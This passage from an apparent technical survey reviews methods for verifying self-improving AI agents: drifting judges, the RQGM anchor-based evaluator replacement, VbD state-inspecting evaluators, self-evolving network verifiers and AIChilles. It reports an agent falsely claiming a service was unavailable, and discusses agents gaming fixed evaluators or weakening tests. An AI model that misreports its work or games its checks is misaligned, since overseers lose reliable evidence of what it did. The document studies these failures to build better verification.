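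Adversarial acceptance of tests also needs a limit on which tests can be candidates. If the agent can write any expected answer, the hardest test for a correct shipping policy is a wrong one, such as a test that requires free shipping on an order of 10. Hillis could safely reward the inputs that defeated the most sorting networks because no input could change what counts as a sorted list.

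## Evaluators that are replaced as the agents improve

Nobody has a program that can decide whether a scientific paper deserves publication, so an agent that writes papers needs an *evaluator*, such as a language model with instructions for judging the work. The Qwen researchers' argument that verification has to keep changing applies here, because the agent may learn to satisfy a fixed evaluator without writing better papers. But if the evaluator changes along with the agent, its standards can drift.

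### A judge small enough to measure exactly

In *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, a small experiment published on his own website, Sarr (2026) studied this drift in a toy model. He could list every possible output, so he could measure the drift without sampling error.

The policy is a small neural network that writes four symbols from an alphabet of eight, so there are 8⁴ = 4,096 possible outputs. Sarr gave each output a fixed true quality. Another small network, the judge, scores the outputs, and the policy trains to raise that score. The judge starts out partly accurate. In the baseline, it also trains on the policy's outputs after every policy update.

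The baseline policy improved in the first iteration but barely improved after that, while the judge's scores for it kept rising. By the third iteration, the policy was producing nearly the same output every time. The judge was then learning from very few kinds of output, and its rankings matched true quality less and less.

The table shows the average results at the end of training. *Alignment* is the rank correlation between the judge's scores and true quality, where 1 means the outputs are in the same order by both measures.

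| When the judge changes | True quality | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| After every policy update (baseline) | 1.594 | 0.449 |
| Never (frozen) | 1.610 | 0.718 |
| Once every 10 policy updates (slower) | 1.912 | 0.674 |
| Once every 10 policy updates, with some corrections from true labels | 1.977 | 0.715 |
| Continuously corrected towards true quality (anchored) | 2.214 | 0.993 |

Freezing the judge prevented drift but barely raised quality. The frozen judge was as well aligned as the slower judge with corrections, yet the policy trained with it ended up much worse. Alignment over all outputs therefore poorly predicts how much a policy will improve. One likely reason is that a policy soon concentrates on the outputs its judge rates highest. If a frozen judge overrates one of them, further training won't correct the error.

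Slowing the judge down needed no labels and still gave about half the anchored judge's gain. Sarr suggests a slower judge gives the policy more time to explore before the judge drifts. The anchored judge had direct access to the true quality, so he treats it as an upper limit, not a practical method.

The gains from slowing the judge may be overstated, because Sarr tried several settings and reported the best. The baseline average also comes from only five runs, one of which got stuck at a much lower quality. Averaging the scores of several judges raised mean quality to 1.747, mostly by avoiding such bad runs. We can't tell from the toy model how slowly a real evaluator should change, but its results are a reason to test the pace of updates before building a more elaborate judge.

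### Freezing the evaluator in stages

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, RQGM, that combines infrequent changes with outside labels. Its name refers to the idea in biology that species must keep adapting to one another, and to a hypothetical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. RQGM relies on measured scores instead of proofs.

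RQGM checks its evaluators against an *anchor*, a set of cases with outside labels. For an evaluator that reviews papers, the anchor was 100 human-written papers, half accepted and half rejected.

1. The system keeps an archive of versions. Each version contains agents that do the work, evaluators that judge it and a "meta-agent" that can edit the code of both.
2. During a stage, one frozen evaluator judges the work of all the agents.
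3. Meanwhile, the system tests new evaluators, the challengers, on the anchor.
4. At the end of the stage, the evaluator with the highest anchor score takes over. The incumbent wins ties.
5. If the evaluator changes, the system erases all scores that depended on the old one. It keeps other evidence, such as the results of running a program's tests.

The evaluator can be replaced when the number of evaluations reaches 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so the stages get longer. As in SEAL, agents never see the results that determine which versions survive.

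Erasing the old scores matters because scores from different evaluators, like scores on different test suites, aren't comparable. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores, replacing the evaluator hardly changed the ranking of the archive.

The anchor score makes allowance for luck. If an evaluator has been right S times and wrong F times, its score is the 5% point of the distribution

Beta(1 + S, 1 + F)

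This is a cautious estimate that the evaluator's true accuracy should exceed with 95% probability. An evaluator that is right on 5 of 5 cases scores about 0.61, while one that is right on 45 of 50 scores about 0.80. The second ranks higher despite its five mistakes because it was tested on more cases.

### What the guarantee covers

Iacob and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse a new evaluator can be. Let Q be an evaluator's true quality on the anchor. If the system's estimate of Q is within η of the truth for every candidate, then

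Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

Suppose η is 0.03 and the incumbent's true quality is 0.80, so its estimate is at least 0.77. A challenger with a true quality of 0.75 could have an estimate of 0.78 and win, but one with a true quality of 0.73 can't win because its estimate is at most 0.76. Quality can fall by at most 0.06, with 0.03 from underrating the incumbent and 0.03 from overrating the challenger.

Estimating quality to within 0.03 takes many test cases. An evaluator that is right on 80 of 100 cases scores about 0.73 under the cautious rule, 0.07 below its observed accuracy. This gap does little harm if all candidates have been tested on the same number of cases, because the rule then lowers their scores by similar amounts. If the system measured every candidate's quality exactly, η would be zero and anchor quality could never fall. With imperfect estimates, anchor quality can fall by up to the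 limit at each replacement, so losses could add up over several stages.

The guarantee also covers only the cases in the anchor. If the shop's anchor has no order of exactly 50, an evaluator that expects a shipping charge on such an order can still have perfect anchor quality.

### Results in coding and paper writing

The paper first appeared in June 2026, and a later revision added results on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks. Agents built on GPT-6 Astra wrote the code, and the benchmark's own tests and an evolving code reviewer each scored it. For comparison, the researchers ran HGM-H, a similar search with fixed evaluation.

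RQGM's best coding agent passed 23 of 28 held-out tasks (82.1%) and HGM-H's passed 21 (75.0%), a difference of only two tasks. Both agents ran at low reasoning effort. At high effort the difference was one task, and GPT-6 Astra in a standard agent program averaged 83.0%, close to RQGM's 85.7%. RQGM also used more tokens to find its best agent, 587 million compared with HGM-H's 429 million. On Polyglot, another coding benchmark, RQGM's agent passed 71.7% of 166 tasks and HGM-H's passed 69.9%, a difference of three tasks.

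The difference was much larger in paper writing, where no tests can supply a score. Each writer produced 100 papers, and four automated reviewers decided whether to accept them.

| Reviewer | Accepted from HGM-H's writer | Accepted from RQGM's best writer |
|---|---|---|
| Sakana, a reviewer with a fixed prompt | 1% | 5% |
| DGM-H, from an earlier self-improving system | 12% | 40% |
| HGM-H | 64% | 86% |
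| RQGM, trained to be harsher on AI-written papers | 10% | 31% |
| Average | 21.8% | 40.5% |

RQGM's best writer took about five times as many tokens to find as HGM-H's, but another RQGM writer averaged 38.8% and took nearly the same number of tokens to find as HGM-H's. The other three reviewers also accepted more papers by RQGM's writer, so the improvement doesn't depend on RQGM's own reviewer either.

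The new writer satisfies several automated reviewers more often, including some that didn't guide its development. It is unclear whether its papers are better science, because no human reviewer read them and the automated reviewers disagreed widely, accepting between 5% and 86% of the same 100 papers.

### Work unlike the anchor's

An evaluator can do well on the anchor but badly on the agents' work if the two differ. The DeepSWE experiment allows a direct check, because the benchmark's tests show which of the agents' patches (proposed code changes) worked.

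The anchor contained patches from three models other than GPT-6 Astra. Its failing patches were nearly right, passing 91% of the tests on average. The table lists the reviewers in the order they took over and compares each one's anchor score with its decisions on patches the agents wrote during the search.

| Reviewer | Anchor score | Working patches accepted | Failing patches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
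| 1 | 0.22 | 95.6% | 100.0% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 3 | 0.22 | 94.1% | 92.9% |
| 4 | 0.22 | 91.6% | 83.8% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 88.9% | 81.8% |
| 6 | 0.36 | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| 7 | 0.48 | 35.0% | 20.8% |

Reviewer 6 had a clearly higher anchor score than reviewer 5 but accepted working and failing patches at exactly the same rate, so its verdicts gave the search no information about which patches worked. Only the final reviewer rejected most failing patches, but it also rejected most working ones.

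Because the reviewers judged different patches, Iacob and colleagues also compared the final reviewer with earlier ones on 337 patches that both had judged. Earlier reviewers accepted 89% of the working patches and 85% of the failing ones, while the final reviewer accepted 47% and 19%. An acceptance from the final reviewer therefore multiplies the odds that a patch works by about 2.5, compared with 1.05 for the earlier reviewers.

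This makes it harder to explain the 82.1% result. The system had replaced the reviewer three times before it produced the winning coding agent, and the final reviewer came later. The earlier reviewers' verdicts barely separated working patches from failing ones, so they probably contributed little to the agent's lead. The reviewers may have helped in another way, since they share code with the agents. One edit in the winning agent's history concerned how to use a review when revising a patch.

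The paper reviewers had a similar problem. Their anchor contained only human-written papers, while the agents produced AI-written ones. HGM-H's reviewer was the most accurate on held-out human papers, at 88%, and accepted 45% of them. It accepted 64% of the papers from HGM-H's writer and 86% of those from RQGM's best writer. The AI-written papers might have been better than the human ones, or the reviewer might have overrated AI writing. Distinguishing between these explanations would require human judgments of the AI-written papers, which the anchor lacks.

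Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators can drift if the anchor is weak or biased, and that even a good anchor limits them to the distinctions in its labels. If the shop began shipping abroad, the owner would therefore have to add some labelled foreign orders to the anchor.

### Accepted outputs as test cases

RQGM tries to make up for missing cases by reusing the agents' own work. When a new reviewer takes over, the system collects the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted. It then rewards the next challengers for rejecting them. A reviewer's score becomes

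½ p₊ + ¼ p₋ + ¼ r

where p₊ is the share of good anchor papers it accepts, p₋ is the share of bad anchor papers it rejects, and r is the share of the collected AI-written papers it rejects.

Suppose a lenient reviewer accepts 80% of the good anchor papers, rejects 80% of the bad ones and rejects 40% of the collected papers. Its score is 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.70. A stricter reviewer accepts 70% of the good anchor papers, rejects 85% of the bad ones and rejects 80% of the collected papers, for a score of about 0.76. The stricter reviewer scores higher even though it is slightly less accurate on the anchor papers.

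The search selected a stricter reviewer. It was 80% accurate on held-out human papers, down from 84% for the reviewer it replaced. It accepted 32% of those papers and 29% to 31% of the papers from RQGM's writers, so the gap in acceptance rates between human and AI-written papers almost disappeared.

The method treats every collected paper as wrongly accepted, though nobody has checked. That may be a reasonable assumption while the writers are weak. As they improve, more of the collected papers will deserve acceptance, and the system will reward reviewers for rejecting them. Equal acceptance rates are also correct only if the two groups of papers are equally good. Having people label even a small sample of the collected papers would show how many were wrongly accepted.

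A test on mathematical proofs gives some evidence that the collected outputs help. The researchers compared the evaluator's grades with human grades on 548 proofs of 20 problems.

| Version of the system | Exact agreement with human grades | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full RQGM | 67.3% | 57.6–76.9% |
| Without collected outputs | 58.8% | 47.6–69.8% |
| Without replacing the evaluator | 56.0% | 44.7–67.2% |
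| Coupled HGM, where grader code evolves but the search keeps a fixed evaluator | 65.7% | 55.9–75.1% |

The full system did best, but all the intervals overlap. The last two versions both kept the evaluator fixed during the search, yet their scores differed by almost 10 points, which is more than the apparent benefit of the collected outputs. Repeated runs would show how much of the differences is due to chance.

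Paper writing with a fixed reviewer gave a clearer result. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 validation papers, so its decisions no longer distinguished better writers from worse ones, much like the Atari tests that nearly every policy passed. In a run that replaced the reviewer but didn't collect accepted papers, the final reviewer was right on 52 of 57 anchor cases (91%), compared with 78% for the fixed one.

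### Checking the work without an answer key

Often nobody has prepared an anchor for an agent's task. In *Verify by Doing*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the evaluator change in this setting too. Their method, VbD, doesn't give the evaluator labels but improves its access to evidence about the work.

In VbD, the evaluator opens the files and queries the saved state of the applications the agent used, rather than relying on the agent's account. In one task, the agent had to send follow-up emails after a webinar and update customer records. It sent the emails but claimed the customer-record service was unavailable. The evaluator accepted this untested claim in the first round. In the second, it queried the saved records and found that the first attempt had created no customer record, while a new attempt had created one.

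Both the agent and the evaluator work from editable instructions, checklists and procedures, and the underlying model doesn't change. VbD attempts each task six times, twice in each of three rounds, and resets everything before the next task. It applies separate rules to three decisions.

- To change the evaluator, the old and new versions inspect the same attempts and write reports. A reviewer with fixed instructions compares the reports twice, in opposite orders, and must prefer the new version both times.
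- To choose an output, the system uses the retained evaluator's findings. It can choose an attempt from an earlier round.
- To change the agent, the system must choose an output that the changed agent has just produced, and that output must clearly win two comparisons, each made in both orders.

Separating these decisions prevents an unrelated edit from getting credit for a good output. In one customer support task, both attempts in the third round failed, but an updated evaluator rated an attempt from the second round above the one VbD had kept. VbD switched to the second-round attempt, which passed, and left the agent's instructions unchanged.

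Lin and colleagues tested the method on AutomationBench, which has 600 office tasks in areas such as finance, sales and human resources. The benchmark's official checks test the final state of the applications. All methods used the same language model, and the figures are averages over three runs.

| Method | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Base model, one attempt | 22.3% |
| Best of six attempts, chosen by VbD's initial evaluator | 31.2% |
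| RQGM, adapted to work without labels | 33.7% |
| VbD without new inspections of files and state | 34.3% |
| VbD without changes to the evaluator | 35.4% |
| Full VbD | 37.0% |
| Search guided by the benchmark's official scores | 42.6% |

Making six attempts and choosing among them accounts for about 60% of VbD's gain over the base model. Changing the evaluator adds 1.6 points, which is less than the standard deviation between runs (about 1.8 points for each of the two versions). But the change also helped on the other two sets of tasks, by 2.4 points in banking and 1.3 in professional documents, so the benefit is probably real but small.

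The adapted RQGM isn't a fair test of the original, because it had no anchor and only six search attempts. The 42.6% result comes from a different search method, which used the official scores both to change the agent and to choose its output. The method's lead over VbD therefore reflects both the difference in method and the value of outside feedback.

The best evidence that the evaluators improved comes from an experiment that ruled out differences in the agent's skill. Lin and colleagues gave each evaluator the same six outputs per task and asked it to choose one. The initial evaluator's choices passed 31.2% of the time, the adapted RQGM's 33.4% and VbD's 35.8%.

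### Errors that comparison does not catch

Lin and colleagues also used the official scores to check which changes to the agent each method had accepted. VbD rejected 89.3% of the changes that made the output worse, and the adapted RQGM rejected 71.2%. The two methods still accepted similar numbers of these changes, 45 for VbD and 49 for RQGM, because VbD had proposed 419 of them and RQGM only 170. For both methods, more than a fifth of the accepted changes that had a measurable effect made the output worse.

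VbD can also discard good changes. In a task that involved scoring customers' accounts, a changed agent gave one account the correct score of 50, while the output it had to beat gave 35. The comparison identified the error but gave it no weight because both scores fell in the "yellow" category. The system chose the correct output but discarded the change to the agent.

An evaluator that looks at the real files can still misinterpret them. In a finance task, the agent had to sort unpaid invoices by how long they were overdue. VbD had a correct report after two rounds, but in the third, the evaluator mistook the time a file was saved for the date of the report. It placed all six invoices in the oldest category and replaced the correct report with a wrong one.

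Comparing reports in both orders corrects for a reviewer's bias towards the first report, but not for a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares with the evaluator. In VbD, the agent, the evaluator and the reviewer all run on the same model, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that all three may misread evidence in the same way. In the shop, the saved orders would show that an order of 50 was charged for shipping, but a model that misread the rule in all three roles would still report the charge as correct.

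## A network verifier that needs new tests to find its errors

Engineers can get correct answers about a computer network by running the router software, or a simulation of it, and seeing where it sends traffic. They don't need a model to interpret a rule. In *Self-evolving network verifiers*, Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever (2026) had coding agents extend a *network verifier*, a program that predicts a network's behaviour from its configuration files. The verifier is the policy here. New tests kept arriving, and their answers always came from the same source.

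Each run of the routers tests only one set of conditions, so running them can't replace a verifier. A network with 50 links, each working or broken, has over a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) possible states. A verifier instead describes the routers' behaviour as logical rules, and a solver checks whether any state could, for example, cut off an office. People normally write these rules by hand, and many networks use features that no one has written rules for yet.

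### Repair the verifier, then try to break it

A test in this study is a *scenario*, which combines a configuration with one set of conditions, such as which links have failed. The oracle returns the routes that the network would use. The solver then answers two questions:

- Do the verifier's rules allow exactly those routes? They should.
- Do the rules allow any other routes? They should not.

The verifier has to pass both checks, because rules loose enough to allow anything would pass the first, and contradictory rules that allow nothing would pass the second.

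The loop works as follows:

1. The system runs an initial set of scenarios.
2. A coding agent receives the failures, along with the oracle's routes, and edits the verifier's rules.
3. The system reruns every scenario, so a repair can't quietly break something that worked before.
4. Once everything passes, a second agent, the *test generator*, reads the verifier's code and the existing scenarios and invents new scenarios to break it.
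5. Any failures go back to the coding agent. The loop ends when every scenario passes and the generator has nothing more to propose.

The starting verifier had about 3,000 lines of code. The coding agent was Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Sonnet 5, and the test generator was always Opus 4.8.

### Adding OSPF areas

One task involved OSPF, a protocol that routers use to find the cheapest paths within an organisation's network. Operators can divide a large network into areas connected by a central one, area 0. Traffic between two outer areas enters and leaves area 0 through border routers. Both coding agents arrived at essentially this rule for the cost of a path from router s in area 1 to router t in area 2:

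D(s, t) = min [d₁(s, x) + d₀(x, y) + d₂(y, t)]

Here x and y range over the border routers of the two areas, and each d is the cost of the lowest-cost path that stays inside one area. If the three parts have costs of 2, 5 and 3, the whole path has a cost of 10.

If link failures split area 0 and separate x from y, that path disappears, even if x and y are still connected through another area. Both agents needed failing scenarios to handle such splits correctly. OSPF also selects a path inside one area over any path that leaves it, whatever the cost, so an inside path with cost 30 is chosen over a detour with cost 10. A verifier without this rule would still pass any test suite in which the inside path was always cheapest.

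The original verifier failed 100 of the 316 initial scenarios, as expected for a feature it didn't support. The agents repaired it until it passed all 316. With a fixed test suite, the work would have ended there. The test generator then found new failures in three of seven rounds with Opus as the coding agent, and in one of nine with Sonnet. After further repairs, Opus's verifier passed all 544 scenarios in its enlarged set, and Sonnet's passed all 648 in its own.

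Two other features in the table are *route reflection*, which lets some routers pass routes on to others in the same network, and L3VPN, which carries customers' private networks over a shared one.

| Feature | Coding agent | Initial scenarios | Final scenarios | Rounds | Rounds with new failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSPF areas | Opus | 316 | 544 | 7 | 3 |
| OSPF areas | Sonnet | 316 | 648 | 9 | 1 |
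| Route reflection | Opus | 484 | 600 | 5 | 1 |
| Route reflection | Sonnet | 484 | 600 | 4 | 0 |
| L3VPN | Opus | 508 | 596 | 13 | 3 |
| L3VPN | Sonnet | 508 | 582 | 11 | 2 |

All six final verifiers passed every scenario in their sets. The paper's text describes new failures in every run, but its table reports none for Sonnet on route reflection. A smaller model, Haiku 4.5, never fully agreed with the oracle on any of the three tasks.

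### Where the expected answers came from

For OSPF areas and route reflection, the oracle was Batfish, a tool that simulates how routers respond to a configuration. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) describes how the tool grew from a research prototype into an industrial product. For L3VPN, the oracle was a set of emulated routers running FRRouting, an open-source routing program.

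The test generator chose the configuration and conditions of each new scenario, the oracle supplied the expected routes, and the coding agent edited the verifier. Neither agent had the job of writing the expected routes, but the paper describes no technical barrier that would have stopped the coding agent from changing them. The tests also need code that matches each of the oracle's routes with the verifier's version. An agent that could edit this code could weaken the tests without changing the oracle, by leaving out routes that disagreed.

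Route reflection shows why this division of work matters. When a router knows several routes to the same place, it makes a series of comparisons until one breaks the tie. One comparison uses the identity of the router that first sent the route, and another uses the length of the *cluster list*, a record of the reflectors the route has passed through. The published standard compares identities first, but Batfish compares cluster lists first when simulating FRRouting. Opus began with the standard's order and changed it only after scenarios from the test generator failed.

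If Opus had also written the expected answers from its knowledge of the protocol, it would probably have used the standard's order again, and the tests would have passed. Batfish supplied the answers, so the generator only had to find a scenario where the order mattered, without working out which order was right.

### Are new inputs safer than new answers?

A wrong expected answer can lead an agent to break a correct program, as GPT-4o did when it debugged with its own tests, while a badly chosen input usually just wastes a test run. New inputs don't change what counts as a correct result, as with Hillis's sorting networks. The test generator can therefore read faulty code without passing on the code's mistakes, as the tester in Code-A1 does.

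The generator can still miss the same things as the coding agent. If both treat the order of two comparisons as irrelevant, the generator may not try a scenario where it matters. The error then goes undetected because a test is missing, and anyone who later thinks of the scenario can add it. If the suite instead contained a test with the wrong expected answer, corrected code would fail that test.

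Some inputs can lead to wrong repairs even when the oracle is reliable. Certain configurations let a network settle into either of two stable states, depending on the order in which messages arrive, but the oracle reports only the state it reached. A correct verifier would allow both states and so fail the second check, and the repair would then make it rule out a state the network can reach. Protogeros and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only networks with one possible outcome. A system that generates its own inputs would need a way to enforce that restriction.

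### When the generator finds nothing more

The loop stops when the test generator has no more scenarios to propose, but failing scenarios may still exist. The perfect final scores don't rule them out, because the agents repaired each verifier until it passed every scenario in its set.

Fresh random scenarios would allow a stronger conclusion. If a verifier passed 300 scenarios drawn at random from those a network actually faces, and none had been used to repair it, we could be 95% confident that its error rate on such scenarios was below about 1%. The generator's scenarios aren't a random sample, so they can't support such an estimate. Exchanging the two OSPF sets would be an easy additional check, since the oracle has already supplied the answers.

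Random tests would miss some errors that the generator can target. For example, the two orders for route reflection give different results only when routes tie on every earlier comparison. Suppose there are six earlier comparisons and two random routes tie on each one a fifth of the time, independently. Only 1 pair in 15,625 (5⁶) would tie on all six and could reveal the difference. A generator that reads the code can set the six values equal.

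Reading the code is less helpful when the verifier lacks a rule, because there is no code to write a test against. Protogeros and colleagues suggest measuring coverage with a form of mutation analysis, which can find rules that no scenario has tested but can't find missing ones.

A failed search also means more if the search is good. *AIChilles* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 programs that AI systems had evolved to score well on fixed workloads. Its tool, of the same name, looks for valid inputs on which an evolved program does worse than the human-written original. It counts how often each line of the evolved program runs and favours inputs that produce new patterns in those counts.

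AIChilles found 49 distinct weaknesses, of which 25 involved running time, 11 memory, 7 crashes or invalid results, and 6 lower-quality results. Four other methods, including random inputs and a single AI agent, had the same six hours per search but found no lower-quality results. Someone using only those methods could easily have concluded that quality had not suffered.

One of the crashes came from a program that spreads a language model's work by copying its busiest components, called experts. The evolved version filled 20 places at a time from a list of the busiest experts. On a valid workload with 8 experts and 288 places, the list had only 8 entries, and the program crashed when it tried to read a ninth. A fixed test suite would have missed this bug if every workload in it had at least 20 experts.

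Zhou and colleagues then ran AIChilles inside the loop that evolved the programs and heavily penalised any candidate with a weakness. The table shows scores on the original workloads.

| Task | Human-written program | Evolved | Evolved with AIChilles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing language models on processors | 21.89 | 26.25 | 21.89 |
| Scheduling database transactions | 2,725 | 4,081 | 2,832 |
| Reordering tables to reuse model computations | 0.692 | 0.730 | 0.712 |
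| Balancing work between experts | 0.126 | 0.141 | 0.153 |
| Sending data between clouds (lower is better) | 626.2 | 627.1 | 627.1 |

Three gains shrank or disappeared, while the gain in balancing experts grew. AIChilles found no weaknesses in the final programs, but it had also filtered the candidates, so this result can't show how many weaknesses remained. The comparison can miss an error that an evolved program inherited from the original, since neither program would do worse than the other.

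The verifier study had a different gap, because its oracle checked routes but not speed. On a network of 18 routers, Opus's OSPF verifier could not finish checking all single-link failures within 20 minutes, while Sonnet's took 0.16 seconds. Both had passed every scenario in their sets. The researchers then told Opus that the verifier must also handle larger networks and gave it a measure of formula size. After two more rounds, the check took 0.4 seconds, and the verifier still passed all 544 scenarios.

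### Errors in the answer source

If the oracle is wrong, the loop builds the same error into the verifier and reports full agreement. Batfish is a hand-built tool, and such tools have bugs. *Metha* (Birkner, Brodmann and colleagues, 2021) compared three well-known network analysis tools with real router software and found new bugs in all three, some of which appeared only with particular combinations of settings. *Extremal Testing for Network Software using LLMs* (2025) reports that Batfish accepted a route with a preference value of −100, which two real routing programs rejected.

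As the verifier improves, the oracle's errors can account for a larger share of the disagreements that the search finds. In an invented example, the oracle is wrong in 1 of 1,000 scenarios and the verifier is initially wrong in 300 others. Only 1 of the 301 disagreements then comes from an oracle error. Once the verifier is wrong in just 1 other scenario, half of the disagreements do. The coding agent treats every disagreement as an error in the verifier, so many of its late repairs could do harm.

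The order of comparisons in route reflection may be an example. FRRouting's manual puts the router's identity before the length of the cluster list, but Batfish uses the reverse order for FRRouting. Protogeros and colleagues cite FRRouting's source code for the order that the agents learned, so the manual may be wrong or out of date. But the route reflection runs checked the verifier only against Batfish, so their 600 passing scenarios can't show how the routers behave.

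A proposed change to Quagga, the program FRRouting descends from, would have moved the cluster-list comparison earlier. In a 2015 discussion, Jakma warned that a network with some routers using the old order and others using the new one might keep switching routes without settling.

The system lets researchers swap one oracle for another, so they could rerun the route reflection scenarios on emulated routers and investigate any differences. Batfish's *Validating the validator* (2020) describes a similar check, in which the developers compare the tool's predictions with data from a customer's network when they first add the network and periodically afterwards. It also says that devising interesting test cases is the hardest part of keeping the tool accurate.

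A verifier meant to predict what a network will do should reproduce even the bugs in the real router software. This makes running that software an unusually good oracle for this task. It has to be the same version that the network uses, since behaviour can change between releases. After an upgrade, the old scenarios are still useful inputs, but they have to be rerun on the new software to get the correct expected results.
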